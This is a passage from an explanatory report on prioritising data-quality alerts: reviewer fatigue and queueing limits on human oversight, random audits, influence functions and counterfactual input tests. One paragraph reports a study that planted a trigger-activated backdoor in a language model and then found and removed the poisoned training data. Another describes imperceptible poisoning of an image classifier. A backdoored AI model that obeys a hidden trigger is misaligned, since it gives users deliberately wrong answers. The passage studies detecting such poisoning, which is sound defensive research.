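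The tests compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue, using four image collections. Each method's score was its accuracy averaged over every division of the work, from all human to all machine. On a collection with 100 image categories, FALCON's lead over the best alternative grew as the expert tired faster. It scored 79.6 against 78.8 with no fatigue, 76.9 against 73.1 with normal fatigue, and 72.4 against 67.4 with rapid fatigue. In those comparisons, the methods had trained on the fatigue pattern they were tested on. With unfamiliar patterns, FALCON still led by two to five points.

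Radiologists reading mammograms made correct recalls 78% of the time at first and 66% after 100 readings. Zhang and colleagues used this measured decline to simulate experts in one test, and FALCON again did better than its rivals.

That decline of 12 percentage points over 100 readings is far slower than Turan's, which is 80 points over 40 reviews. The difference has a large effect on which alerts are worth escalating. Suppose a reviewer has just reached her capacity and has 40 alerts left, two of them dangerous. Putting one more alert ahead of them makes each later review slightly less reliable. On Turan's curve, each later review loses about 2 points, so she would miss 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 more dangerous alerts on average. The extra alert is therefore worth adding only if it has more than about a 4% chance of being dangerous. On the radiologists' curve, each later review loses 0.12 points,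 and the extra alert needs only about a 0.3% chance. The average alert in this queue has a 5% chance, so a reviewer who tired as fast as Turan's should skip many of the below-average ones, while one who tired like the radiologists should look at nearly all of them. Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people who approve agents' actions.

An expert can also have limited time without getting tired. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) gives each expert a fixed number of cases and assigns different weights to different mistakes. Its method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to get each case right, then searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the lowest expected weighted total of mistakes. The paper tests DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine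 simulated fraud analysts and a classifier. In the central setting, missing a fraud had about 17 times the weight of rejecting an honest customer. DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of mistakes by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the alternatives in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

The analysts in that experiment are as accurate on their last case as on their first. Every alert also gets a decision, so the result is about who should handle each alert, not which alerts to leave unread. FALCON weights all mistakes equally. So neither of these experiments, nor Turan's, tests what happens when a reviewer who gets tired works through alerts in order of estimated impact.

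Queues produce a similar pressure even when nobody tires. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks drafts written by AI, with new tasks arriving at random. If ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, the average wait contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 when the team is half busy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. As the team gets busier, each minute spent on one draft delays the others more, so the best policy is to raise the risk threshold for checking a draft. Some of the missed errors then come back as extra work and lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo derive this mathematically and do not report observing it in a workplace.

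The wait for review matters most when an action can be reversed only for a limited time. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, counts an escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than that time, and requires the system to treat the action as denied. Suppose one operator handles an average of 12 cases an hour. In the queueing model that *SARC* uses, the average wait is 25 minutes if 10 cases arrive per hour and 55 minutes if 11 arrive. For a bank that can recall a payment for half an hour, that one extra case per hour would push the average wait past the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before any failure.

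### A testbed that sorts findings by severity

All these models start from a risk score or a set of cases and allocate the reviewer's time. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for the step before this, in which a system sorts its monitors' findings into those a person should see and those it only tracks.

Boston and colleagues adapt their sorting from failure mode and effects analysis, a method used in industries such as aerospace, car making and medical devices. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, work out the consequences of each, and rate each failure to decide what to fix first. They traditionally rate severity, how often the failure occurs and how easy it is to detect. Boston and colleagues propose rating severity, probability and exposure, meaning how widely the effects spread. Their four levels of severity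 come from an American military safety standard.

| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop and escalate at once |
| Critical | Gives materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews before anyone relies on the result |
| Marginal | Gives degraded but usable results | Periodic sampling |
| Negligible | Has little effect on operations | Automatic handling |

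The testbed contains a set of ten financial documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for each of 120 invented companies. For 100 of the companies, it also contains a version of the set with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a wrong supplier. An early-stage AI system with two known defects processed all 220 sets. It read every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

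The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The system sent the 10,210 rated marginal to automatic tracking and the 243 rated critical to people. Boston and colleagues describe this as a 43-fold cut in the volume analysts must review.

A cut in volume measures only how much the system set aside, and keeping one finding in 43 at random would achieve the same cut. To show that the system kept the right findings, someone would have to investigate a sample of those it kept and those it set aside, and count how many in each group led to a worthwhile repair. Boston and colleagues report no such check. The sorting was also simpler than the full method, because it used severity alone, without probability or exposure. Each monitor had a suggested severity before the experiment began, so the system in effect sent people whatever two particular monitors found.

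One of those monitors accounts for 220 of the 243 critical findings, and all 220 came from a fault in the simulator. The simulator counted hidden files that a Mac had added to each set, so the monitor checked for 20 documents and reported ten missing. Without that monitor, only 23 findings would have gone to people, and the reduction would have been 445-fold. Removing it would therefore improve the measure tenfold without making the system any better at recognising important findings.

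A single monitor produced 10,057 of the tracked findings, which resulted from the first defect, in which every document was read as an invoice. Each finding was marginal by itself, but one repair should remove nearly all of them. Boston and colleagues argue that such defects are the most important to fix, yet their routing rule would have sent none of these findings to a person. As with the lender's blank postcodes, the group should have ranked far above the individual findings in it.

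Across the 100 companies with both versions, the monitors' findings looked the same whether or not the documents contained a planted error, so no way of ranking those findings could have brought the errors to a reviewer. Boston and colleagues conclude that the system's defects masked the errors. That is plausible, since a program that misreads every document will misread the faulty ones in the same way. But the monitors measured things like the completeness of the extracted fields and the time each stage took, so they might have missed a wrong supplier even in a sound system. Repairing the two defects and rerunning the test would help to separate these explanations.

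### Tiers set by consequence

Setting severity in advance is better justified when nobody can yet estimate probabilities. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), a framework for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system and how closely it should monitor the system afterwards. Its monitoring rules sort the ways a system could cause harm into four tiers, using five judgements: how bad the consequence is, how widely it could spread, how well tested the safeguards are, how current the evidence is, and how quickly anyone would detect the harm.

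The rules apply in order, and the first that fits decides the tier. A possible harm enters the top tier if its consequence is in the top two of four classes and its protection has at least one serious gap. The gap may be a safeguard whose effectiveness nobody has measured, evidence that is out of date or unresolved, or detection that could come after the harm begins. If the detection time is unknown, detection counts as too slow. A severe or irreversible harm never drops below the second tier, however good the safeguards are. By default, people review top-tier signals every week and bottom-tier signals once a year.

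Suppose the lender worries that a fault in its model could cause unlawful refusals, which it puts in the second-highest class of consequence. It has tested its safeguard recently, but because nobody knows how long such a fault would go unnoticed, the rules put the fault in the top tier. If a drill shows that staff notice the fault within a day, and refusal letters go out after three days, the fault moves down to the second tier. Treating an unknown detection time as a bad one gives the lender a reason to run the drill. Otherwise, a team could keep a danger low in the ranking by never measuring it.

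The tiers avoid the priority score's difficulty with rare disasters, but like other severity rankings, they don't account for whether a problem is likely to be real or whether a review would fix it. Srivastava hypothesizes that such tiers prevent more harm than monitoring by frequency or spreading effort evenly, at least where the frequent problems are not the severe ones. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and the framework's only full worked example, a customer-service agent, uses invented figures.

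When there is more to monitor than staff can handle, an organisation using R-BED monitors the highest tiers first but reserves a share of the effort for random audits, selected regardless of tier. Srivastava does not specify how large that share should be. The organisation lists whatever it cannot monitor and may not treat a lack of alerts there as evidence of safety.

### What random audits reveal about low-ranked alerts

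A team that reviews only its top-ranked alerts cannot tell from them how many important alerts it has missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove a general version of this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, for any filter that decides which items people examine. Two queues can have identical alerts at the top and completely different ones at the bottom, so people must also sample the rest to learn what they missed, however carefully they check the top.

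Suppose a team leaves 10,000 low-ranked alerts unread in a month, and a share *q* of them matter, meaning that checking one would have changed a decision. If the team audits *n* of them at random, the chance of finding none that matter is about (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. With *q* at 1% and *n* at 299, that chance is just under 5%. So if the team audits 299 alerts and finds none that matter, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unread alerts, or fewer than 100, matter. Srivastava calculates that 29 such audits would only show that the share is below 10%, and that showing it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

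Small samples are therefore likely to detect common failures but may miss rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing some audits at random, and calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of all cases are failures. If only 1% were failures, 17 audits would have a 16% chance, and a 99% chance would require 459.

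Suppose three of the 299 audited alerts matter. The best estimate is then that 1% of the unread alerts matter, or about 100, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20 to 290. If reviewers found 60 important alerts at the top of the queue in the same month, the ranking probably put fewer than half of the important alerts where reviewers would see them.

Even a clean audit can leave a lot of doubt. With 60 important alerts found at the top and an upper limit of 100 missed below, the team can be confident only that it caught more than about 37% of the total. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that when important items are rare, a tiny share of the unread pile can still be a large share of all the important items. They also show that the number of audits needed to rule out *m* missed items among *N* unread ones grows roughly as *N*/*m*. A small random audit can therefore reveal a very bad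 ranking, but it takes a much larger one to show that a ranking is very good. To be 95% confident of having caught at least 90% of the important alerts in this example, the team would have to rule out seven or more misses, which means auditing about 3,500 alerts, a third of the pile, and finding no important ones.

The audits can also estimate how much money is lost by leaving alerts unread. If the three alerts would each have cost £600, the average loss per audited alert is about £6, or £60,000 a month across the unread pile. If a check takes five minutes, reading the pile at random saves £1.20 a minute, so a reviewer who still has alerts worth £3 a minute should deal with those first, even though the total loss in the pile is large. If the last alerts she reaches are worth only 50p a minute, the ranking is doing worse than random selection at that point and needs repair.

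Audits should cover each kind of alert separately. In Boston and colleagues' testbed, one monitor produced 98.5% of the tracked findings, so a single random audit would almost certainly have led someone to the misread documents. But 30 random audits would be expected to include fewer than one finding from all the other monitors combined. Auditing a few findings from each monitor solves this problem. No practical number of audits will reliably find a single disaster among 10,000 alerts, since 299 random audits have only a 3% chance of including it.

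Alves and colleagues similarly suggest giving every expert some randomly chosen cases from time to time. If a program sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate will look worse than her colleagues'. Random cases allow a fair comparison and provide new data on how each person's accuracy changes.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every important alert she sees. If she recognises 80% of them, 299 clean audits bring the limit down to 1.25% instead of 1%. Srivastava proposes measuring the recognition rate by planting known errors among the cases people review, at a realistic workload. If audits came at the end of a long day, and the auditor tired as quickly as Turan's reviewer does, she would recognise only a fifth of the important alerts, and the pile could still contain up to 500 of them after 299 clean audits.

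## Influence functions for ranking training-data problems

A faulty training record affects decisions only through the model that learns from it, so inspecting the record doesn't reveal its effect. The direct test is to remove the record, retrain the model and compare the two models' decisions. A lender with 5,000 suspect records would need 5,000 training runs to test each one. An influence function estimates the result of this test from the existing model, without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to find observations that dominate an analysis. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to apply it to larger machine-learning models.

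### Reweighting one example

Write ℓ(*z*, θ) for the loss on a training example *z*, a number that is larger the worse a model with parameters θ fits that example. Training on *n* examples looks for the parameters θ̂ at which the average loss, *R*(θ), is lowest. At the lowest point the slope is zero in every direction:

∇*R*(θ̂) = 0,

where the gradient ∇ lists the slope for each parameter.

Now give *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + εℓ(*z*, θ). The lowest point moves by a small amount Δ, and the slope there must again be zero. Close to θ̂, the slope of *R* is about *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. To first order, then,

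*H*Δ + ε∇ℓ(*z*, θ̂) = 0, so Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*, θ̂).

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. By the chain rule, any smooth quantity *Q* that depends on the parameters then changes by about

change in *Q* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*Q*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ̂).

The last factor is the example's pull on the parameters. *H*⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the other examples constrain the model tightly. ∇*Q* measures how much that change affects the quantity of interest. A badly wrong record can pull hard on the parameters and still have almost no influence if *Q* hardly depends on the parameters it changes.

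The formula suits ranking because ∇*Q*(θ̂)ᵀ*H*⁻¹ is the same for every training example. This term takes the most computation, but a program only has to compute it once and then multiply it by each example's gradient.

### A decision the estimate misses

Suppose a team acts whenever the mean of five readings exceeds 3.5, and the readings are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18. The mean is 6, so the team acts, but a detector flags the 18. The mean is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(*x* − θ)², which has gradient θ − *x* and Hessian 1. The estimated effect of removing the 18 is therefore (6 − 18)/5 = −2.4, which gives a mean of 3.6 and leaves the decision unchanged. But the actual mean without the 18 is 3, so the team should not act.

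| Reading removed | Estimated mean | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 3 |

The estimate correctly ranks the 18 first, but a team that checked only the anomalies predicted to change its decision would not check it. The estimate understates the effect of removing the 18 because it extrapolates from a tiny cut in its weight. As the weight on the 18 falls, the total weight of the readings also falls, so each further cut of the same size moves the mean more.

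Linear regression has an exact formula, which *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) extends from single records to groups. For one record, the formula divides the first-order estimate by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the record determines the model's own prediction for it. In a simple mean, every reading has a leverage of 1/*n*, which is 0.2 here, so the exact result is −2.4/0.8 = −3. With 1,000 readings, the first-order estimate would be off by only 0.1%. But a very unusual record can have high leverage even in a large dataset, so the first-order estimate is least accurate for the kind of record that an anomaly detector flags.

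### Choosing what to measure

The formula works for any smooth *Q*, and the choice of *Q* determines what "impact" means. Suppose the lender suspects two training records. Removing record A would raise the scores of 1,000 applicants by 4 points each, but all of them are far above the cut-off. Removing record B would lower the scores of 50 applicants by 2 points each, and 20 of them are less than 2 points above the cut-off. A is 40 times as influential as B by total change in scores, but removing A would change no decisions, while removing B would change 20.

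Most research uses the loss on a set of test cases as *Q*, but loss is as imperfect a guide to decisions as accuracy is. Computing it also requires knowing the right answers. Grens, Simões and colleagues (2026) used the prediction itself as *Q* in *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions*, because they were preparing for a space mission that will study the atmospheres of distant planets, where nobody knows the right answers. Their method measures how much a training example changes a prediction, but not whether the change makes the prediction better or worse.

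The lender can use an applicant's margin, the distance between their score and the cut-off, as *Q*. The approval itself wouldn't work because it is a yes or a no, so a tiny change in the parameters almost never alters it, and the formula would give zero for nearly every record. A record matters to that applicant if removing it is predicted to move their score across the cut-off. In the five-number example, the predicted change of 2.4 is far too close to the margin of 2.5 to show reliably whether the decision would change. Adding up the cost of all the decisions that removing a record is predicted to change would approximate its decision impact.

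### Finding wrong labels

Koh and Liang tested whether a reviewer could use influence to find wrong labels. They flipped the spam label on a random 10% of 4,147 emails and trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the result. They then simulated a reviewer who checks the emails in a given order and corrects any wrong label. Over 40 repeats, the simulated reviewer repaired the data with fewer checks when emails were ranked by influence than when they were ranked by the model's training loss on each email or checked in random order.

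Ranking by influence beat ranking by training loss, but the two rankings are closely related. Koh and Liang assumed that the reviewer had no test data, so they scored each email by its influence on the loss for that same email. For logistic regression, that score is the square of the model's error on the email, multiplied by a measure of how unusual its words are. Multiplying by this measure helps because an unusual record can pull the model towards itself, which makes its own error smaller. In linear regression, a record with a leverage of 0.9 shows only a tenth of the error it would show if training had left it out. The experiment therefore supports correcting training loss for leverage, but it does not test ranking by decision impact, because the score does not take any decision into account.

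Another of their experiments does start from a particular prediction. A model trained on 20,000 diabetic patients predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving three returns among four children, and the new model made wrong predictions for many children. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. Measuring each training patient's influence on one wrong prediction did reveal it, because the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

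All four of those records were correct. The problem was that the other 20 were missing, and deleting the most influential records would have made it worse. In the priority score, influence helps estimate the loss at stake but not the probability that a record is wrong, which a team has to get from another source, such as the detector.

Records that look ordinary can also be influential. Koh and Liang attacked a classifier of dogs and fish one test image at a time, each time imperceptibly altering one of the 1,800 training images. This reversed the model's answer for 57% of the test images they tried. A detector that looks for odd pixels would probably have missed the altered images, although they stood out in the network's internal representation.

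Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, repeated the search for wrong labels on a harder problem and varied the quantity of interest. They gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 small photographs and trained a neural network on them. They used another 5,000 photographs with trusted labels to define good behaviour. The table shows the share of wrong labels among the 10% of photographs ranked most harmful. LiSSA computes the influence function described above, and TracIn, a related method, adds up each example's estimated effects at several points during training.

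| Quantity measured on the trusted photographs | LiSSA | TracIn |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 65% | 54% |
| Score of the correct class | 49% | 83% |
| Margin of the correct class over its closest rival | 78% | 70% |

Random selection found 20%. When Li and colleagues removed the top-ranked tenth and retrained, TracIn improved accuracy by 3.2 percentage points using the class score as the quantity of interest, but by only 1.1 using loss. The choice of quantity thus mattered about as much as the choice of method, and loss, the usual default, was never the best choice on this measure. Their main comparison includes random selection and two measures of image similarity but not ranking by training loss, so it doesn't show whether either method beats that alternative, which requires the least computation.

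### Biased human feedback

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two answers and then scores new answers. If those people prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model learns that preference too. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried to find such choices among 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. In one version of the data, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer, and in another, 4.17% to favour the more flattering one. They then ranked the comparisons by their estimated influence on the reward model's loss on a small, carefully chosen set. For length bias, this set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also short.

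They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen biased label ranks above a randomly chosen unbiased one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Influence scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while the other ranking methods scored about 0.6. One of those was self-confidence, which normally means the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Training loss here is minus the logarithm of that probability, so ranking by either gives the same order. Influence clearly beat what amounts to a ranking by training loss on this task.

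Part of the advantage came from the chosen set of short, good answers, which in effect specifies the bias to look for. Self-confidence doesn't use this set. Two other methods that measured each comparison's distance from the set did no better than self-confidence, so influence made better use of the same examples. As few as 50 examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With a set drawn from a different collection, the score for length bias fell to 0.62.

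Min and colleagues also ranked the original data, without any flipped labels, and asked people to review the 100 comparisons ranked as most harmful. The reviewers judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100. The ranking therefore greatly reduced the number of checks needed to find each wrong label in real data, although it was compared only with random checking. The review did not establish how many of the 47 changed the reward model's preferences.

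### Tracing what a language model learned

Influence rankings for language models are hard to test because nobody knows which training text is responsible for an answer. To address this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed all sentences with a certain property, such as using "himself" or "herself", from a body of text. They trained one small language model on the full text and another on what remained. If only the first model could do a related task, the removed sentences were probably responsible. They then checked whether those sentences appeared among the ten ranked highest by influence.

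The comparison method was BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share with a query. The table gives the best result of three influence methods on the larger models.

| What the model had learned | Responsible sentences in the influence top ten | Word search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "there are all cars" | up to 86% | worse |
| When to use words like "anymore" | up to 51% | worse |
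| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about the same |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | up to 35% | worse |

Word search thus matched or beat influence in two of the four grammar tests. It did poorly on facts partly because Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each sentence by the difference between its score for the right answer and its score for a wrong one. For word search, that difference cancels everything except the answer, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. When they ranked by the score for the right answer alone, word search improved substantially.

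Many of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant in a looser way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", but such sentences count as misses here. The results also come from a single training run for each model, and from a sample of five million sentences, because scoring all the text would have taken too much computation.

A more direct check is to remove the top-ranked examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. Li and colleagues did this after planting a backdoor in an eight-billion-parameter language model. In certain contexts, a trigger made the model give a chosen wrong answer 81% of the time. When they used TracIn to rank training examples by their influence on that answer's score, 95% of the examples in the top 5% were poisoned. Removing the top 10% and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, with little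 effect on ordinary accuracy. When they ranked examples by their influence on the loss over the whole response instead, only 57% of the examples in the top 5% were poisoned, and this figure varied widely between training runs.

The simplest ranking in that experiment used the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters in any direction and tends to be large when training loss is large. It did no better than chance, plausibly because the model had learned the poisoned examples well and so had low loss on them. But three of the four attribution methods also did poorly. Even with the best choice of quantity, at most 32% of the examples in their top 5% were poisoned. Influence methods can therefore find a few decisive records that simpler rankings miss, but a team can't assume that a particular method will.

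### The smallest set that reverses a conclusion

Ranking records one by one doesn't show how many of them would have to be wrong to change the decision, which matters for triage. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest share of a dataset whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Testing every possible set is impractical. With 400 observations, there are over a billion ways to remove four, and testing them all at one second each would take more than 33 years.

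Their method estimates how much each observation influences the result and sorts the observations by that estimate. It then removes the observations that most support the conclusion, one at a time, until their estimated effects add up to enough to reverse it. The analyst then reruns the analysis without that set. If the conclusion reverses, this proves that it was fragile, however rough the estimates were. If it doesn't, another set of the same size might still reverse it.

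In a study of microcredit (small loans to poor people) in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 reversed the sign of the loans' estimated average effect on household profits. In a large trial of health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other results that Broderick and colleagues examined held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

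Standard errors do not measure this fragility. Suppose the influence scores follow a bell curve, and call their spread the noise (scaled so that the standard error is the noise divided by √*n*). Removing the most influential 1% of observations then moves the result by about 0.027 times the noise. With 16,500 observations, a result of 0.02 times the noise is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would report as significant, yet removing 165 observations could reverse its sign. More data would shrink the standard error but not the shift from removing 1%. A result can be this fragile even when every observation is accurate and the model is correct, if the effect is small compared with the noise.

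The test gives a team a short list of the records on which a conclusion depends, and these are worth checking whether or not they look unusual. It can also help the team decide when to stop checking. If the team suspects 0.5% of its records, and a conclusion holds after the removal of any 5%, then removing the suspect records can't reverse it. This reasoning doesn't apply to correcting records, because correcting a value can change a result more than removing the record would.

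The weakness of the first-order estimate also affects this test. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the test to gene activity data, argues that poor accuracy for large sets does little harm, because a conclusion that only a large set can reverse is robust anyway. That argument assumes that the estimates identify small decisive sets correctly, which they fail to do in the five-number example. The 18 is the only reading whose removal lowers the mean, and its estimated effect is too small to bring the mean down to 3.5, so the method would report that no set of readings can reverse the decision. Recalculating once without the 18 reveals the mistake, which is a good reason never to skip the final run.

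Every dataset also has a most influential set of points, so finding one is not necessarily alarming. Konrad and Kuschnig calculated how large the greatest influence would be by chance in linear regression, so an analyst can test whether a particular set has too much. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, head size appeared to have no relation to leg length, with an estimate of 0.011. Removing one bird raised the estimate to 0.219, far more than chance would explain. Someone may have swapped that bird's two measurements when entering them. In a well-known dataset on incomes, removing 1% of the data raised the estimated advantage of being male from 0.062 to 0.099, and removing a different 1% lowered it to 0.021, but chance could explain both shifts.

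The data-dropping test shows whether a set could change the conclusion, while excessive influence is a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the set. A record that meets both conditions should go near the top of the queue. A record with excessive influence can wait if it can't change the conclusion.

### The debate about reliability

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single lowest point, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Neural networks have many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The loss may then be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and *H*⁻¹ either doesn't exist or can reverse the sign of an estimate. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe the usual remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that never curves downwards and add a small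 constant to its diagonal, called damping. Koh and Liang used damping and found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects for the 100 most influential examples in a neural network, though the network had only 2,616 parameters.

Sindlinger and colleagues point to earlier research showing that, with such remedies, the estimate no longer predicts what removal and retraining would do. In reply, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive influence functions by following the effect of one example through every step of training. They prove that, under certain conditions, this effect approaches the influence function as training continues, even if the loss has no single lowest point. In a small test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the effect and the influence function reached about 90% late in training.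 The proof assumes that training settles at a low point, so it is less reassuring about a language model whose training stops early.

Influence estimates are also hard to check against retraining, because two runs on identical data give different models when the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Several studies found that influence functions predicted the results of retraining badly, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute this to noise in the comparison: "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Suppose that removing a record lowers an applicant's score by 0.1 points on average, while scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting the effect at two standard errors would take 800 training runs with the record and 800 without it, so a single pair of runs provides almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

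This supports the mathematics more than it supports using influence for triage. If chance moves an applicant's score ten times as far as the suspect record does, checking the record will hardly make the decision about her more reliable, and the lender would do better to average several models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found examples whose removal hardly changes the average prediction but greatly changes how much predictions vary between runs. A ranking by average effect would put such records near the bottom.

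Konrad and Kuschnig emphasise that influence functions systematically underestimate the effects of both extreme records and groups of records. For example, adding a second 18 to the five readings raises the mean to 8. The influence estimate is that removing both 18s would lower the mean by 3.3, to 4.7, but the true mean without them is 3. Removing only one leaves a mean of 6, so a team that tests records one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A single fault, such as the lender's broken web form, can produce thousands of such duplicates.

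There is little reason to use the approximation where an exact formula exists, as in linear regression. Elsewhere, it may be good enough, because a ranking needs only the right order. Grens and colleagues compared their estimates with real retraining and found that the true effects were mostly larger, because of leverage, but strongly correlated with the estimates. The order is less reliable when leverage differs a lot between records. A record with a leverage of 0.5 has twice its estimated effect, so it may rank below a low-leverage record whose true effect is smaller.

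Influence methods often rank the same data differently, and Li and colleagues show that this need not mean any of them is wrong. They used a model simple enough to calculate the effects almost exactly, and the rankings still changed with the quantity measured and with whether they removed an example or gave it more weight. The way the model adjusts mattered most. The ranking for a single further training step had almost no correlation with the influence function's ranking, which assumes that training continues until the loss reaches a new minimum. A lender that retrains from scratch each year should therefore expect different records to matter than one that updates its model every night.

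### Cost at the scale of language models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Min and colleagues trained only a small, 42-million-parameter add-on to their language model, but even its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an approximation that needs only the examples' gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. Calculating influence on a different quantity would take little extra time, but a newly trained model would need the 11-hour compression again. That would be awkward at a company like Meta, which retrains some models every few hours.

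Influence is much easier to calculate for small models. Grens and colleagues calculated it for 6,810 training examples in each of five versions of their data in 75 seconds, and estimated that retraining without each example in turn would have taken 24 hours.

A team that can do a few training runs can combine the two approaches. It ranks the suspect records by estimated influence, removes the top 64 together and retrains. If the decisions change, it splits the group in half and repeats the test. If a single record is responsible, finding it takes about six more rounds. If the decisions stay the same, the team can probably review the whole group later, unless the errors in it cancel out. In a dataset on crime in American communities, Konrad and Kuschnig found four highly influential records that had little effect as a group. Removing two of them raised the estimated relation between race and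 crime by more than 22%, and then removing the other two lowered it by more than 10%.

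## Changing a suspect item to see whether the decision changes

An influence function estimates how a decision would differ without one training record. For a live input, a tester can measure the difference directly, because a program can usually score the same applicant or patient again in a fraction of a second. In this counterfactual test, the tester alters or removes the suspect item, runs the system again and compares the decisions.

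### One patient, ten replacements

In this example with invented figures, a hospital program sets the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The program halves the dose if the patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly, is above 130 micromoles per litre. One record gives a creatinine of 8, which is hardly possible in an adult, and the program recommends the full dose.

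To find out whether the odd value affects the program's decision, a pharmacist draws ten values that this patient could plausibly have had and runs the program on each.

| Replacement values | Recommended dose | Extra cost of having given the full dose |
|---|---|---|
| 78, 80, 83, 85, 88, 94, 102, 115 | Full | £0 |
| 138 | Half | £400 |
| 150 | Half | £1,600 |

Two of the ten replacements change the decision, so the flip probability is 20%. The average loss from leaving the value alone is £2,000/10 = £200. In general, with a recorded value *x*, replacements *x*₁ to *xₖ*, a decision *d* and a loss *L*,

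flip probability = (number of replacements for which *d*(*xⱼ*) ≠ *d*(*x*)) / *k*,

average loss = (1/*k*) Σ [*L*(*d*(*x*), *xⱼ*) − *L*(*d*(*xⱼ*), *xⱼ*)].

The average loss is the *L* in the priority score. An 8 is almost certainly wrong, and a repeat blood test would reveal the true value. So if the test takes a nurse five minutes, the alert is worth about £40 per minute of the nurse's time. This assumes the program chooses the right dose when it has the right value.

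Ten draws give only a rough estimate, since two changes in ten are consistent with a true flip probability anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A thousand draws would narrow that to about 2.5 percentage points either way, and would take almost no time for a program this fast. More draws don't correct the error that comes from choosing unsuitable replacements.

### Replacements that could not have happened

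If the pharmacist replaced the 8 with values drawn evenly between 0 and 1,000, the range the field accepts, 87% of them would be above 130 and the alert would look urgent. If she used the hospital's average of 85 instead, the dose would not change and the alert would look worthless. She would learn little about this patient from either result.

The choice of replacement values depends on how the error probably arose. If someone left off the last digit, the true value lies between 80 and 89, the full dose is right, and nobody needs to repeat the test. If the laboratory mixed up two samples, the 8 contains no information about this patient, and the replacements should come from similar patients' results.

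Related fields cause a subtler mistake. Many laboratories use creatinine to calculate a filtration rate, which they store as a separate field. If the program sets the dose by the filtration rate, changing creatinine alone will never change the dose, because the stored rate was calculated from the 8. The pharmacist has to recalculate the rate for every replacement value. She should also take account of fields that are only statistically related to creatinine. If urea, another waste product, is three times the normal level, the patient's kidneys are probably failing, and most of the plausible creatinine values are above 130.

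### Missing values that need no repair

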